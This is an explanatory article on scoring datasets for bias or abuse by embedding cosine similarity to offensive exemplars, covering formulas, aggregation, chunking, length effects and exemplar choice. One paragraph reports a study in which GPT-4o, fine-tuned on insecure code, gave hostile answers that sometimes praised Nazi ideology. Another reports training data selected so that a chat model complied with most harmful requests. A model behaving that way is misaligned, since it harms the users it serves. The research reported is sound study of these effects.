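# Scoring datasets for bias by their embedding similarity to offensive text, and whether the scores track harm

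## What does it mean to score a dataset by its similarity to offensive text?

Scoring a dataset by its similarity to offensive text is a way to audit a collection too large for anyone to read. An auditor gathers texts known to be abusive, called the exemplar set, and uses a computer to compare them with every entry in the dataset, called the corpus. Entries close to the exemplars get high similarity scores, and the auditor combines the scores of all the entries into a figure for the corpus. Researchers and companies use versions of this method on the text and images that train AI models, and on the posts that social media platforms moderate. The result is often called a bias score, although "bias" can mean several different things.

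Machines do the comparing because modern datasets are too large for people to check. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists three popular collections of training text, the Pile at 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), RedPajama at 1 trillion and Nemotron-CC at 7 trillion, and notes that some of the documents contain toxic language. Reading the smallest of them would take one person well over a thousand years without a break. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) reports that the makers of a set of 12 million images checked 50,000 by hand, less than half a percent, and found one that contained nudity. Question 16, from a standard questionnaire for dataset makers, covers content that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety", and nobody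 can answer it honestly for 12 million images by looking through them.

### From a text to a number

The comparison depends on an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers of fixed length. That list is the text's embedding. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings end up with similar lists, which lets a computer treat likeness of meaning as closeness in space. Picture each embedding as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, -1 if they point in opposite directions. For two embeddings v and w,

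cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the two arrows' lengths multiplied together. Each length is the square root of the sum of that list's squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths corrects for the dot product's tendency to be larger for longer arrows, which Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing*.

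Suppose an encoder represents each text with only two numbers, and an abusive example has the embedding (3, 4). A dataset entry at (4, 3) has a dot product with it of 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the entry counts as very similar to the abusive example. Another entry, at (4, -3), has a dot product of 12 - 12 = 0, so its cosine is 0 and it counts as unrelated.

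Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers per text, and a cosine of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing which encoder produced it. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains that if embeddings spread evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would have cosines close to 0. For an encoder with 384 numbers per text, they would typically deviate from 0 by around 0.05. Trained encoders instead crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so unrelated texts can still have a large positive cosine, and how large depends on the encoder.

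What counts as "similar" also depends on the embedding model. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), the notion of similarity a model learns "depends entirely on what it was trained ...". An encoder may respond far more to subject matter than to attitude. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that cosines for texts on one subject typically fall within a band only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when the texts express opposite sentiments. An attack on a group and a defence of it could therefore have similar embeddings.

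*Understanding and Detecting Hateful Content using Contrastive Learning* (González-Pizarro and Zannettou, 2022) applies the idea to images, comparing 420 antisemitic and Islamophobic phrases with 5.8 million images from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that has one encoder for text and another for images and places both in a single space, where the cosine similarity between a phrase and a picture can be measured. The phrase "cute cat sleeping" brought up pictures of sleeping cats. A phrase calling for the murder of Jews brought up pictures of Hitler, though it does not mention him. The study counted a cosine of 0.3 or more as a match and kept only images that matched at least ten phrases, which left about 21,000. When tested against hand labels, the method had a precision of 0.54, so nearly half of the images it flagged were neither antisemitic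 nor Islamophobic.

### What the word "bias" runs together

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) criticizes researchers for applying the labels "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" to effectively the same data. The differences between these terms matter when deciding what a score measures.

Whether wording is offensive depends on how something is said, regardless of whom it concerns. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the toxicity classifier Perspective API, defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. A string of obscenities about a late train would meet this definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise the definition as vague and empirically shaky in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

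The working definition of hate speech in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that attacks people, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. It excludes communication about states and public officials, so an obscene tirade against a finance minister's budget is offensive but not hate speech. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, and *xList-Hate* (2026) describes legal, institutional and scholarly definitions that differ substantially in scope and in how severe a statement must be to prompt action.

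*A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a stereotype as a widely held but oversimplified belief about a social group. People can express stereotypes politely, and researchers disagree about whether a stereotype has to be negative. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), a pair of bias tests in Spanish and Catalan, counts only negative beliefs. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) also includes praise, such as the "model minority" myth. An exemplar set made of insults seems unlikely to detect that kind of praise.

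A single sentence can contain offensive wording, hate speech or an explicit stereotype, but it can't show that groups are unevenly represented. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) sorts types of bias by where an auditor could measure them, and places the over- or under-representation of groups at the level of the whole dataset. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of medical data on adults in which pregnant people make up 5 percent. A model trained on that data has little to learn from about pregnancy, even though no record is offensive.

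Some audits already report toxicity and bias separately. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests built around the EU's AI Act, measures the "toxicity" of training data as the average output of a toxicity classifier over its sentences. It measures "bias" as how unequally positive sentiment is spread across groups, based on the words around terms such as "female" or "Christian". A sample of 2,000 items from the Pile scored 0.013 for toxicity and 0.455 for inequality of sentiment. The two figures are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared, but the inequality can't be inferred from the toxicity figure alone.

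Harm is different again, because it happens to people. Corvi and colleagues use the philosophy of language to separate what an utterance does, such as demeaning a group, from its effects, such as reinforcing that group's low standing. Two broad kinds of harm recur in the literature. Representational harm lowers how people see a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites a search engine that returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". Allocational harm deprives people of opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or housing. Representational harm can lead to allocational harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) gives an example of demeaning in which online ads contained the word "arrest" more often when people searched for names associated with Black people. An employer who saw such an ad while looking up an applicant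 might well pass them over.

A training corpus could also make a model behave worse. The model might demean people or help deny them a loan, or it might do damage unrelated to social groups, such as giving dangerous advice.

### Three claims a score might support

Measurement researchers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. A similarity score measures closeness to some chosen texts. Anyone who calls it a score for bias or harm is claiming something more, usually one of these:

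- The judgement claim: people would find this content harmful.
- The abuse claim: this content corresponds to abuse that people have suffered in the world.
- The training claim: a model trained on this content will do harm.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. An auditor can test the judgement claim by asking people to rate the entries. The abuse claim requires reports from the groups concerned, and the training claim requires training a model and observing what it does. Ratings are much cheaper to collect than the other evidence, but they can't establish the other two claims on their own.

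Take "Obviously bisexuals are messed up", a sentence that Corvi and colleagues quote from ToxiGen, a large dataset for training toxicity classifiers. Most people would call it demeaning, and it should lie close to any sensible set of exemplars. But a language model wrote the sentences in ToxiGen, as material for classifiers. The judgement claim can hold for an entry like this although nobody ever used it to attack anyone. (It would become abuse the moment somebody posted it at a bisexual person, and its embedding would stay exactly the same.)

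A dataset can also be judged offensive without making the final model more harmful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a growing share of 4chan posts, up to 25 percent. The raw models grew more toxic as the share rose. The researchers then steered the models' internal activity away from toxicity during writing. With this steering, the models trained on 4chan posts were, up to a point, less toxic than the one trained without them. On this evidence, whether offensive data does harm depends on what the developer does after the initial training.

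Inoffensive data can also produce a harmful model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time, including some that praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions. A rater looking for insults would have found none in the 6,000 training answers, and an encoder would probably not place those answers near a collection of slurs.

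### Why auditors use similarity at all

A word list is an older and simpler tool that flags any entry containing a listed term. The builders of C4, a well-known web corpus, used one to filter it. *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets* (Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung, 2020) describes how choosing text by keyword can pick up slurs used between friends and miss hateful writing, which often relies on sarcasm and metaphor. Classifiers trained on text gathered this way also tend to wrongly flag words like "women". The paper uses an early relative of the similarity score, measuring the cosine between the main topic words of a hate speech dataset and the keywords that researchers commonly search for, to show how far the choice of keywords shaped the data.

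A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can go beyond a fixed vocabulary. But its users must accept someone else's definition of toxicity, and they sometimes depend on someone else to keep the tool available and unchanged. Perspective API became the standard tool of this kind, and Jigsaw is closing it at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues document that Jigsaw also retrained it without notice. When other researchers rescored a popular benchmark with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. An auditor who keeps a copy of an encoder and publishes the exemplars can at least compute the same score again later.

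The bigger advantage of similarity is that it needs few labelled examples and can be adapted quickly to new kinds of content. Schramowski and colleagues used fewer than 1,700 labelled photographs to adapt CLIP to spot inappropriate images, though they tuned the model's text prompts instead of comparing images directly with examples. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at TikTok that compares new videos with a handful of "seed" videos from each emerging trend. The team could respond to a trend within a day, whereas updating a classifier took five days on average. On three trends that they checked by hand, the similarity system found over 95 percent of the offending videos and the classifier found less than 3 percent.

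That gap somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the similarity system had examples of each trend to work from and the classifier had seen none. The result mostly shows how useful a few examples are. The encoder also needed many labels to train. Liang and colleagues trained it on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels.

Much the same is true of a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, described in *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and designed for rules that keep changing. It compares each post with a library of past decisions. When the platform changes its rules, moderators edit the labels and thresholds in the library without changing the models. In the team's test set of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, a policy change altered the correct label for 10,000. The library held 40,000 cases, and the model that prepares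 posts for comparison was trained on 100,000 annotated examples. The system saves work when the rules change because people have already done this labelling.

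## How is the score computed, step by step?

To score a corpus, an auditor splits it into entries, runs every entry and exemplar through the encoder, and computes the cosine between each entry and each exemplar. A comment checked against 500 abusive texts therefore has 500 cosines. The auditor reduces these to one similarity score for the comment, then combines the scores of all entries into a corpus score. Both steps discard information, and using a different method for either one can reverse which entry or corpus looks worse.

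### From many cosines to one score

Write x for the embedding of an entry and e₁, …, eₘ for the embeddings of the m exemplars. The usual rules are:

- Nearest exemplar: score(x) = the largest of cos(x, e₁), …, cos(x, eₘ)
- Top-k mean: score(x) = the average of the k largest of these cosines
- Mean: score(x) = (cos(x, e₁) + … + cos(x, eₘ)) / m
- Centroid: score(x) = cos(x, c), where c = (e₁/|e₁| + … + eₘ/|eₘ|) / m

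The centroid c is the average of the exemplars after the auditor has scaled each of them to length 1.

Liang and colleagues used the nearest-exemplar rule to test the TikTok system, giving each video its highest cosine similarity with any seed video. Under this rule, an entry needs to resemble only one exemplar to score high, which suits an exemplar set that mixes unrelated kinds of abuse. But a single bad exemplar, such as a bland sentence mislabelled as abusive, can raise the scores of thousands of entries. Adding exemplars can also raise an entry's score but never lower it, so if an auditor doubles the exemplar set and sees higher scores, that doesn't necessarily mean the corpus is worse.

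The top-k mean guards against a stray exemplar because an entry needs several close matches to score high. An entry with cosines of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.9 under the nearest-exemplar rule, 0.7 under the mean of the top two and 0.45 under the mean of all four. The top-k mean is the same as the nearest-exemplar rule when k = 1 and the plain mean when k = m.

The choice of rule can change which of two entries scores as worse. Suppose the exemplars are a racist slogan at (1, 0) and a sexist joke at (0, 1). One entry repeats the slogan exactly, so it also lies at (1, 0). Another lies halfway between the exemplars, at (0.707, 0.707).

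| Rule | Entry at (1, 0) | Entry at (0.707, 0.707) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest exemplar | 1 | 0.707 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Centroid | 0.707 | 1 |

By the mean rule, an exact copy of a racist slogan ranks below a text that copies neither exemplar. The copy has a cosine of 0 with the sexist joke, and the average counts that against it. The more varied the exemplar set, the more an entry loses for being abusive in only one way. (Some auditors group the exemplars and use one centroid per group, which softens the problem.)

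### Why the mean and the centroid give the same ranking

In the table, the mean and centroid rules produce different numbers but put the entries in the same order. They always do. Scale the entry and the exemplars to length 1 and each cosine becomes a plain dot product. The average of the dot products with the exemplars equals the dot product with the average exemplar, which is c. A dot product is the cosine times both lengths, and the entry now has length 1, so

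mean score = cos(x, c) × |c|

The length |c| is the same for every entry, so multiplying by it can't change their order. In the example, c is (0.5, 0.5) and its length is 0.707, so the centroid scores of 0.707 and 1 become mean scores of 0.5 and 0.707.

*Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses this step to prove that the highest score an entry can reach depends on the texts it is compared with. The square of the centroid's length, |c|, equals the average cosine over all pairs of exemplars, including each exemplar paired with itself. If a hundred exemplars all had a cosine of 0 with one another, their centroid would be only 0.1 long. No entry could then have a mean score above 0.1, however offensive it was, but the centroid rule could still give it a 1. Mean scores from two different exemplar sets are therefore on different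 scales.

The two rules agree only if the auditor scales the exemplars to length 1 before averaging them. *HatePrototypes* (Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin, 2025) averages the raw embeddings of hateful posts and then scales the result, and does the same for harmless posts. Exemplars with longer vectors then have more influence on the average. With raw exemplars at (10, 0) and (0, 1), an entry at (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.995 with the raw centroid and an entry at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.10, though both have a mean cosine of 0.5 with the exemplars. The order makes no difference when the encoder returns vectors that all have length 1.

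Using a centroid reduces the computation needed. Scoring 10 million entries against 1,000 exemplars takes 10 billion cosines under the nearest-exemplar or top-k rule, but only 10 million with a centroid, after averaging the exemplars once. Because of the equivalence, the mean rule needs no more cosines than the centroid. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, averaged their reference examples partly to reduce computation. Auditors who want nearest neighbours can speed up the search with an index. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses one called FAISS to find the Bluesky posts closest to the average embedding of each moderation label.

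The same algebra can save work on a related measure, the average similarity between entries in a corpus. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports this average for a random 500,000 tweets, which form about 125 billion pairs, because computing it for the full collection was too demanding. But the average over all pairs can be computed from the sum of the scaled vectors, without comparing individual pairs. Liu and Shu (2026) used that shortcut in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* to get exact averages for 6.06 million Reddit comments.

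### Subtracting similarity to acceptable text

Part of a high cosine may come from the encoder's crowded embeddings or from a shared subject, and not from abuse. An auditor can remove some of this by choosing a contrast set of acceptable texts and subtracting the entry's similarity to them:

score(x) = mean cosine with the exemplars − mean cosine with the contrast texts

Suppose one comment has a mean cosine of 0.80 with the exemplars and 0.78 with the contrast texts, and another has 0.60 and 0.40. The first comment ranks higher if the score uses only similarity to the exemplars. Subtracting similarity to the contrast texts gives the first comment 0.02 and the second 0.20, so the second ranks higher.

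The formula comes from the Word Embedding Association Test, which was introduced in 2017 to detect stereotypes in the embeddings of single words. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give a version for whole sentences in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. They take neutral sentences about a social group, compute their mean cosine similarity to positive statements, and subtract their mean cosine similarity to negative statements, such as one calling a person unreliable. In this version, a low score suggests bias against the group.

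Schröder and colleagues' algebra applies here too. If c is the centroid of the exemplars and b the centroid of the contrast texts, then

score(x) = cos(x, c − b) × |c − b|

The score therefore depends on a single direction, from the acceptable texts to the abusive ones. If the exemplars are attacks on immigrants and the contrast texts are recipes, that direction probably reflects immigration more than abuse, and a sober news report about visas could score high. Contrast texts on the same subjects as the exemplars are a better choice.

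He and colleagues tested how a contrast set affects the ranking. They used a variant of the method that compares gradients, the changes to a model's parameters that training on an example would produce, instead of embeddings. Their reference set was ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and their contrast set was the same ten requests with safe answers. They ranked the entries of Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions and responses, and trained a chat model on either the 100 highest-ranked entries or the 100 lowest. When they ranked without the contrast set, the model complied with 47 percent of harmful requests after training on the top entries and 53 percent after training on the bottom ones. With the contrast set, the figures were 67 and 4 percent.

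Subtracting one cosine from another also changes the scale, because the difference can range from -2 to 2, although real scores will usually stay well inside those limits. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) scores stories written by language models for gender stereotypes by subtracting their cosine with a "female" centroid from their cosine with a "male" one. It incorrectly gives the possible range as -1 to 1.

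### From entry scores to a corpus score

Suppose every entry in corpus A has a similarity score of 0.40. In corpus B, 95 percent of the entries score 0.35 and the other 5 percent score 0.90.

| Summary | Corpus A | Corpus B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.378 | How close are the entries on average? |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.35 | How close is a typical entry? |
| Share above 0.70 | 0% | 5% | How much of the corpus is very close? |
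| Highest score | 0.40 | 0.90 | Is anything in the corpus very close? |

Corpus A scores worse on both the mean and the median. But if each corpus has a million entries, B contains 50,000 that are very close to the exemplars and A contains none. Someone looking for abusive material to remove needs the share of entries above the similarity threshold, which depends on where the auditor sets it. The mean is more useful for detecting a slight shift across a whole corpus, though a shift that small may come from subject matter or style.

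Rare material barely changes a dataset's mean score. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, and one of its tasks contains fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Suppose that 100 unsafe examples score 0.90 and the rest score 0.35. The mean is then 0.355, only about 0.005 higher than it would be without the unsafe examples. In the benchmark, each method scores every training example against a reference set, and the benchmark counts how many of the unsafe examples are among the top scorers instead of averaging the scores.

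Averages have another weakness when the auditor uses a contrast set, because scores can then be negative and cancel out positive ones. A corpus in which half the entries score 0.2 and half score -0.2 has the same mean as one in which every entry scores 0. To avoid this cancellation, Schröder and colleagues count a set of supposedly neutral items as biased if even one item is biased. Their concern about averages is sound, but applied to web text, this rule would classify practically every large corpus as biased.

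The score can also be a count. *IndiCASA* (2025), which tests language models for stereotypes in the Indian context, counts how many of a model's outputs lie closer to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite, and treats any departure from 50 percent as bias. A few extreme entries can't dominate a count, but the count ignores how much closer each output is, so a difference of 0.001 weighs as much as one of 0.3. The 50 percent mark also relies on the two sentences being true counterparts. Abusive exemplars and ordinary acceptable texts are not counterparts, and in most corpora far fewer than half the entries should lie nearer to the abuse.

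Readers may not be able to tell from a score's name whether a higher value is better or worse. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) describe Mean Average Cosine Similarity in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. Despite its name, this score is the average of 1 minus the cosine, taken over all the words under test and all the sets they are compared with, so a higher value means less similarity.

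### How long an entry should be

A corpus of web pages can be scored by page, paragraph or sentence, and long entries can hide short pieces of abuse. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove why this happens when an embedding is an average. Take k sentence embeddings of length 1, and let D be the average of 1 minus the cosine over all pairs of different sentences. The average cosine between the sentences and their centroid is then

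√(1 − D × (k − 1)/k)

For unrelated sentences, D is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/√k. If a page of ten unrelated sentences contains one that exactly matches an exemplar, the page's cosine with that exemplar is only 0.32. For a page of four, it would be 0.5.

Gao and colleagues also tested a real encoder, because encoders read a text as a whole instead of averaging finished sentence embeddings. They joined sentences from scientific papers in groups of ten and encoded each group as a single text. The more varied the sentences were, the further the text's embedding was from the embeddings of the individual sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with gradients in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. In long answers with only a few unsafe passages, the harmless words masked the signal from the unsafe ones.

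The usual answer is chunking, which means cutting each document into shorter pieces and scoring them separately. The auditor then needs a single score for the whole document. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) represents a document by averaging its chunk embeddings, which brings the dilution back. Kumar and colleagues instead score each sentence of a story and keep the most extreme score. When they compared this with the average over all sentences, the two methods agreed on whether a story leaned male or female in 87 percent of cases. They take this as reassurance, but for about one story in eight, the direction of the lean depended on the aggregation rule alone.

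Scoring a document by its highest-scoring chunk makes long documents more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each harmless sentence has an independent 1 percent chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless document of eight sentences has an 8 percent chance of a false alarm, and one of 200 sentences has an 87 percent chance. An auditor can avoid this by reporting the share of chunks above the threshold, but then long documents count more in the corpus score because they have more chunks.

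Very short chunks lose meaning. Proskurina and colleagues quote a joke that their classifiers kept missing, whose question is a simple sum and whose answer is an insult about how long Ethiopians live. Splitting the text after each sentence would separate the question from the answer, leaving a sum and an odd remark about life expectancy. Overlapping chunks of several sentences would usually keep the two together.

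Truncation is easier to overlook because software often drops text beyond the encoder's limit without warning. Abuse in the fifth paragraph may therefore never reach the encoder. Liu and Shu found that an earlier study of Reddit, by Liu, had cut comments off at 256 tokens for its main result and at 128 for a follow-up. The study had also built the embeddings differently in the two analyses, so their results were not on the same scale.

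Length can change a cosine even when the content stays the same. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then to their first 20, and so on up to 150, and measured how similar the comments were to one another at each length. The average cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with the encoder DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet. They didn't compare the comments with abusive exemplars, but length would probably affect those cosines for the same reason: longer comments lay closer to a direction that all the embeddings share, and exemplars would share it too.

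Length doesn't always affect the cosine this much. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested another encoder on 4,410 examples, found no part of the embedding that strongly tracked length, and concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift the cosine much. Liu and Shu found that even BGE, which was very sensitive to length on Reddit, was barely sensitive to it on answers from the Stack Exchange question sites, so an auditor has to test the encoder on the corpus being scored.

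Liu and Shu offer an easy way to check how much of a gap comes from length. The earlier Reddit study had reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed far less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which preserved only the lengths, and the replacements still reproduced 81 percent of the difference. Someone comparing two corpora could do the same, drawing the replacements from both. If most of the gap remains, that part comes from length.

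Scoring entries within bands of similar length removes much of the problem. Another popular correction, subtracting the corpus's average embedding from each entry's embedding and rescaling the resulting vectors to length 1, is riskier. When Liu and Shu applied it to 293 short stories from an earlier experiment, it reversed a real effect, making the stories written with AI help appear less alike than the others instead of more alike.

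### What a report must state

Another auditor can reproduce a corpus score only if the report gives:

- the exact encoder and version, and how it forms one embedding from a text, for example by averaging over all tokens or by taking the last one
- how the auditor cleaned and split the text, with the chunk length, any overlap, and the point at which the encoder cut entries off
- the exemplars and contrast texts themselves, since a description of them isn't enough to recompute anything
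- the scoring rule, including k, any scaling or subtraction of averages, and any approximate search index, which may miss the true nearest exemplar
- the corpus summary, the threshold, whether documents or chunks carry equal weight, and how the auditor drew any sample

Some of these details are worth reporting even if they seem minor, because they can change the result. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) identifies tokens that, when inserted, raise the similarity of unrelated sentences towards the average, so leftover symbols from a web page might alter a score. The encoder's version is also worth reporting. Jeliński and colleagues point out that further training changes a model's embedding space, which makes raw scores from two versions hard to compare. They instead describe each sentence by its similarities to a fixed list of 1,000 other sentences, which each version encodes separately.

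Liu and Shu also ask researchers to publish the average cosine similarity between random pairs of texts as a baseline. In their Reddit data, it was 0.924 for DeBERTa, 0.520 for BGE and 0.111 for mpnet. A score of 0.60 would be far below the baseline for DeBERTa, slightly above it for BGE and far above it for mpnet.

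## Which exemplars are used, and how are they grouped?

The exemplar set determines what a similarity score measures. If it contains only insults against women, the score measures closeness to those insults, and a corpus full of antisemitic conspiracy theories may score low. Borrowing an existing hate speech dataset takes less time than writing a good set from scratch, but the auditor inherits its makers' choices of topics, groups and search terms. The auditor must then decide whether to treat the exemplars as one group or several. Grouping the same exemplars differently can change which entries score highest.

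Borrowed exemplars sometimes come from datasets that don't define hate speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found that 23 had no stated definition and another 71 used somebody else's. An auditor can compute a score from a dataset with no definition, but can't say precisely what the score measures.

### Where exemplars come from

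Exemplars can be words from a list, posts that people have labelled, or text written by a language model. They can also be prototypes, which are vectors computed from labelled examples.

| Exemplars | Target groups covered | Languages covered | Indirect abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Groups whose slurs the compiler knows | Quick to extend to a new language | Almost none |
| Labelled posts | Groups that the collectors searched for | Dozens, with English far ahead | Some, if the collectors looked beyond keywords |
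| Machine-written text | Any group the developer names | Those the model writes well | As much as the developer asks for, in the model's style |
| Prototypes | Groups in the labelled examples | Those in the examples that the encoder also handles | Depends on the examples and the encoder |

Keyword lists are the easiest exemplars to build for languages with little labelled text. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets for African languages, took some of its keywords from existing lexicons and others from social media users, whom influencers asked to submit abusive words in their own languages through an anonymous form. People who hear such words every day probably know more of them than researchers do.

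Labelled posts give an encoder more context than single words do, but their coverage is uneven. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 75 datasets in which the United States and Britain were over-represented. They also found that 70 of their 135 datasets drew on Twitter, so exemplars borrowed from such datasets are often very short. This could matter when an auditor scores long web pages, because text length can affect cosine similarity.

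A developer can ask a language model for the same number of sentences about every group, all without slurs, as in the ToxiGen dataset. But those sentences may resemble one another in ways unrelated to abuse. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, studied a similar problem in tweets. They trained three classifiers on a dataset whose makers had searched for one sentence pattern, an identity group followed by a negative verb, as in "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms". The classifiers' F1 scores (which combine precision with recall, the share of target posts found, on a scale from 0 to 100) were 71 to 74 on held-out tweets from that dataset, but only 51 to 59 on more varied tweets.

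Some of the varied tweets attacked groups that the training data didn't cover, but this explained only part of the drop, because scores on the groups it did cover were still only 52 to 65. A similarity score could have the same problem if the encoder responds to sentence structure, and this would be likely to happen with machine-written exemplars that all follow the model's usual phrasing.

Proskurina and colleagues averaged the vectors of example posts into two prototypes, one hateful and one harmless, and gave each new post the label of the closer prototype. They report that as few as 50 examples per class are enough, though their main tests used 500. In one of these tests, the encoder was a version of the language model BERT that they had trained on openly hateful posts. As an ordinary classifier, it had an F1 score of 43 on a dataset of posts that imply stereotypes. With prototypes made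 from that dataset's own training posts, the score was 71.

Results still depend on the encoder. Proskurina and colleagues built prototypes from the same posts in an implicit hate dataset using four BERT models. The model trained on that dataset got an F1 score of 74, while the three trained on other datasets got only 57 to 61. The prototypes were weakest on incitement. Models trained on other datasets recognised only 40 to 58 percent of it and missed lines such as "White Alabama is counting on you", which contains no insult or explicit threat.

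### What a keyword search leaves out

Most hate speech datasets start from a search because hate is rare. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that less than 3 percent of tweets are hateful. At that rate, a team would have to label more than 33,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. Wang and colleagues found that 73 of their 135 datasets used keywords or hashtags to find posts. Others collected posts from particular users or from pages where abuse was likely, and many combined several methods.

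Rahman and colleagues measured what such searches miss. If N is the number of hateful posts in a dataset and H is the number of those that contain a word from a standard list of slurs and swear words, then

relative coverage = 100 × (N − H) / H

They assigned a relative coverage of 0 to four well-known datasets built by keyword search, since such a search returns only posts with listed words. A fifth, which combined keywords with random sampling, had a value of 10.4. To build their own dataset, they trained five kinds of classifier on five older datasets, ran all the classifiers on a random sample of tweets, and had people label a random selection of the tweets that any classifier rated as likely to be hateful. The new dataset's relative coverage was 14.6. Because the formula divides by H instead of N, this means that about 12.7 percent of the hateful tweets in the dataset contained no listed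 word. The real share on Twitter may well be higher, because the classifiers had learned from datasets built mostly around keywords.

Hate without the usual words is also harder to detect. In the team's test set, a BERT classifier found 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that contained a listed word, but only 4 of the 15 that didn't. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise estimate, though the other two classifiers showed the same pattern. If the exemplars in a similarity audit lacked some kinds of hate, the scores would not reveal the gap, because entries resembling those kinds would get low scores.

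A search can also fill the exemplar set with one person's writing. In a dataset that Rahman and colleagues discuss, a single user wrote 96 percent of the racist tweets. The centroid of those tweets would reflect that user's style and obsessions as much as it reflected racism.

Subject matter gets into the exemplars too. *Comparative Survey of German Hate Speech Datasets* (Bertram, Schäfer and Mandl, 2023) ranks the words most characteristic of the abusive posts in nine German datasets. "Merkel", the name of the chancellor at the time, was in the top ten in four of them. An auditor who used those posts as exemplars might find that ordinary political news scored high. The team behind GermEval 2018, one of the four, noticed that some harmless words appeared often in their offensive tweets and never in the others, so they added inoffensive tweets containing the same words. An auditor can do the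 same with a contrast set.

How much a keyword search skews a sample can depend on the balance of the keywords. *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization* (2024) reports that tweets collected with a broad set of political keywords had roughly the same mix of ideologies as a baseline dataset. But using only the left-leaning or only the right-leaning half of the keywords produced a heavily skewed sample. The same could happen with hate speech if a keyword list contains many slurs against one group and few against another.

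### An early way to measure the pull of the search words

In 2020, Ousidhoum and colleagues compared the topics of eleven hate speech datasets, in seven languages, with general lists of search keywords. By "bias" they meant the effect of keyword selection on a dataset, not prejudice against a group. They identified the topics with a topic model, an algorithm that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same posts. They represented each topic by its most prominent words.

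Let topic t contain the words w₁, …, wₙ, and let the keywords be v₁, …, vₘ. The two ways to compare them are

Sim₁(t) = (1 / nm) × the sum of cos(wⱼ, vₖ) over all pairs of a topic word and a keyword

Sim₂(t) = the largest cos(wⱼ, vₖ) over all such pairs

For a dataset with T topics, the metrics are the averages over topics:

B₁ = (Sim₁(t₁) + … + Sim₁(t_T)) / T

B₂ = (Sim₂(t₁) + … + Sim₂(t_T)) / T

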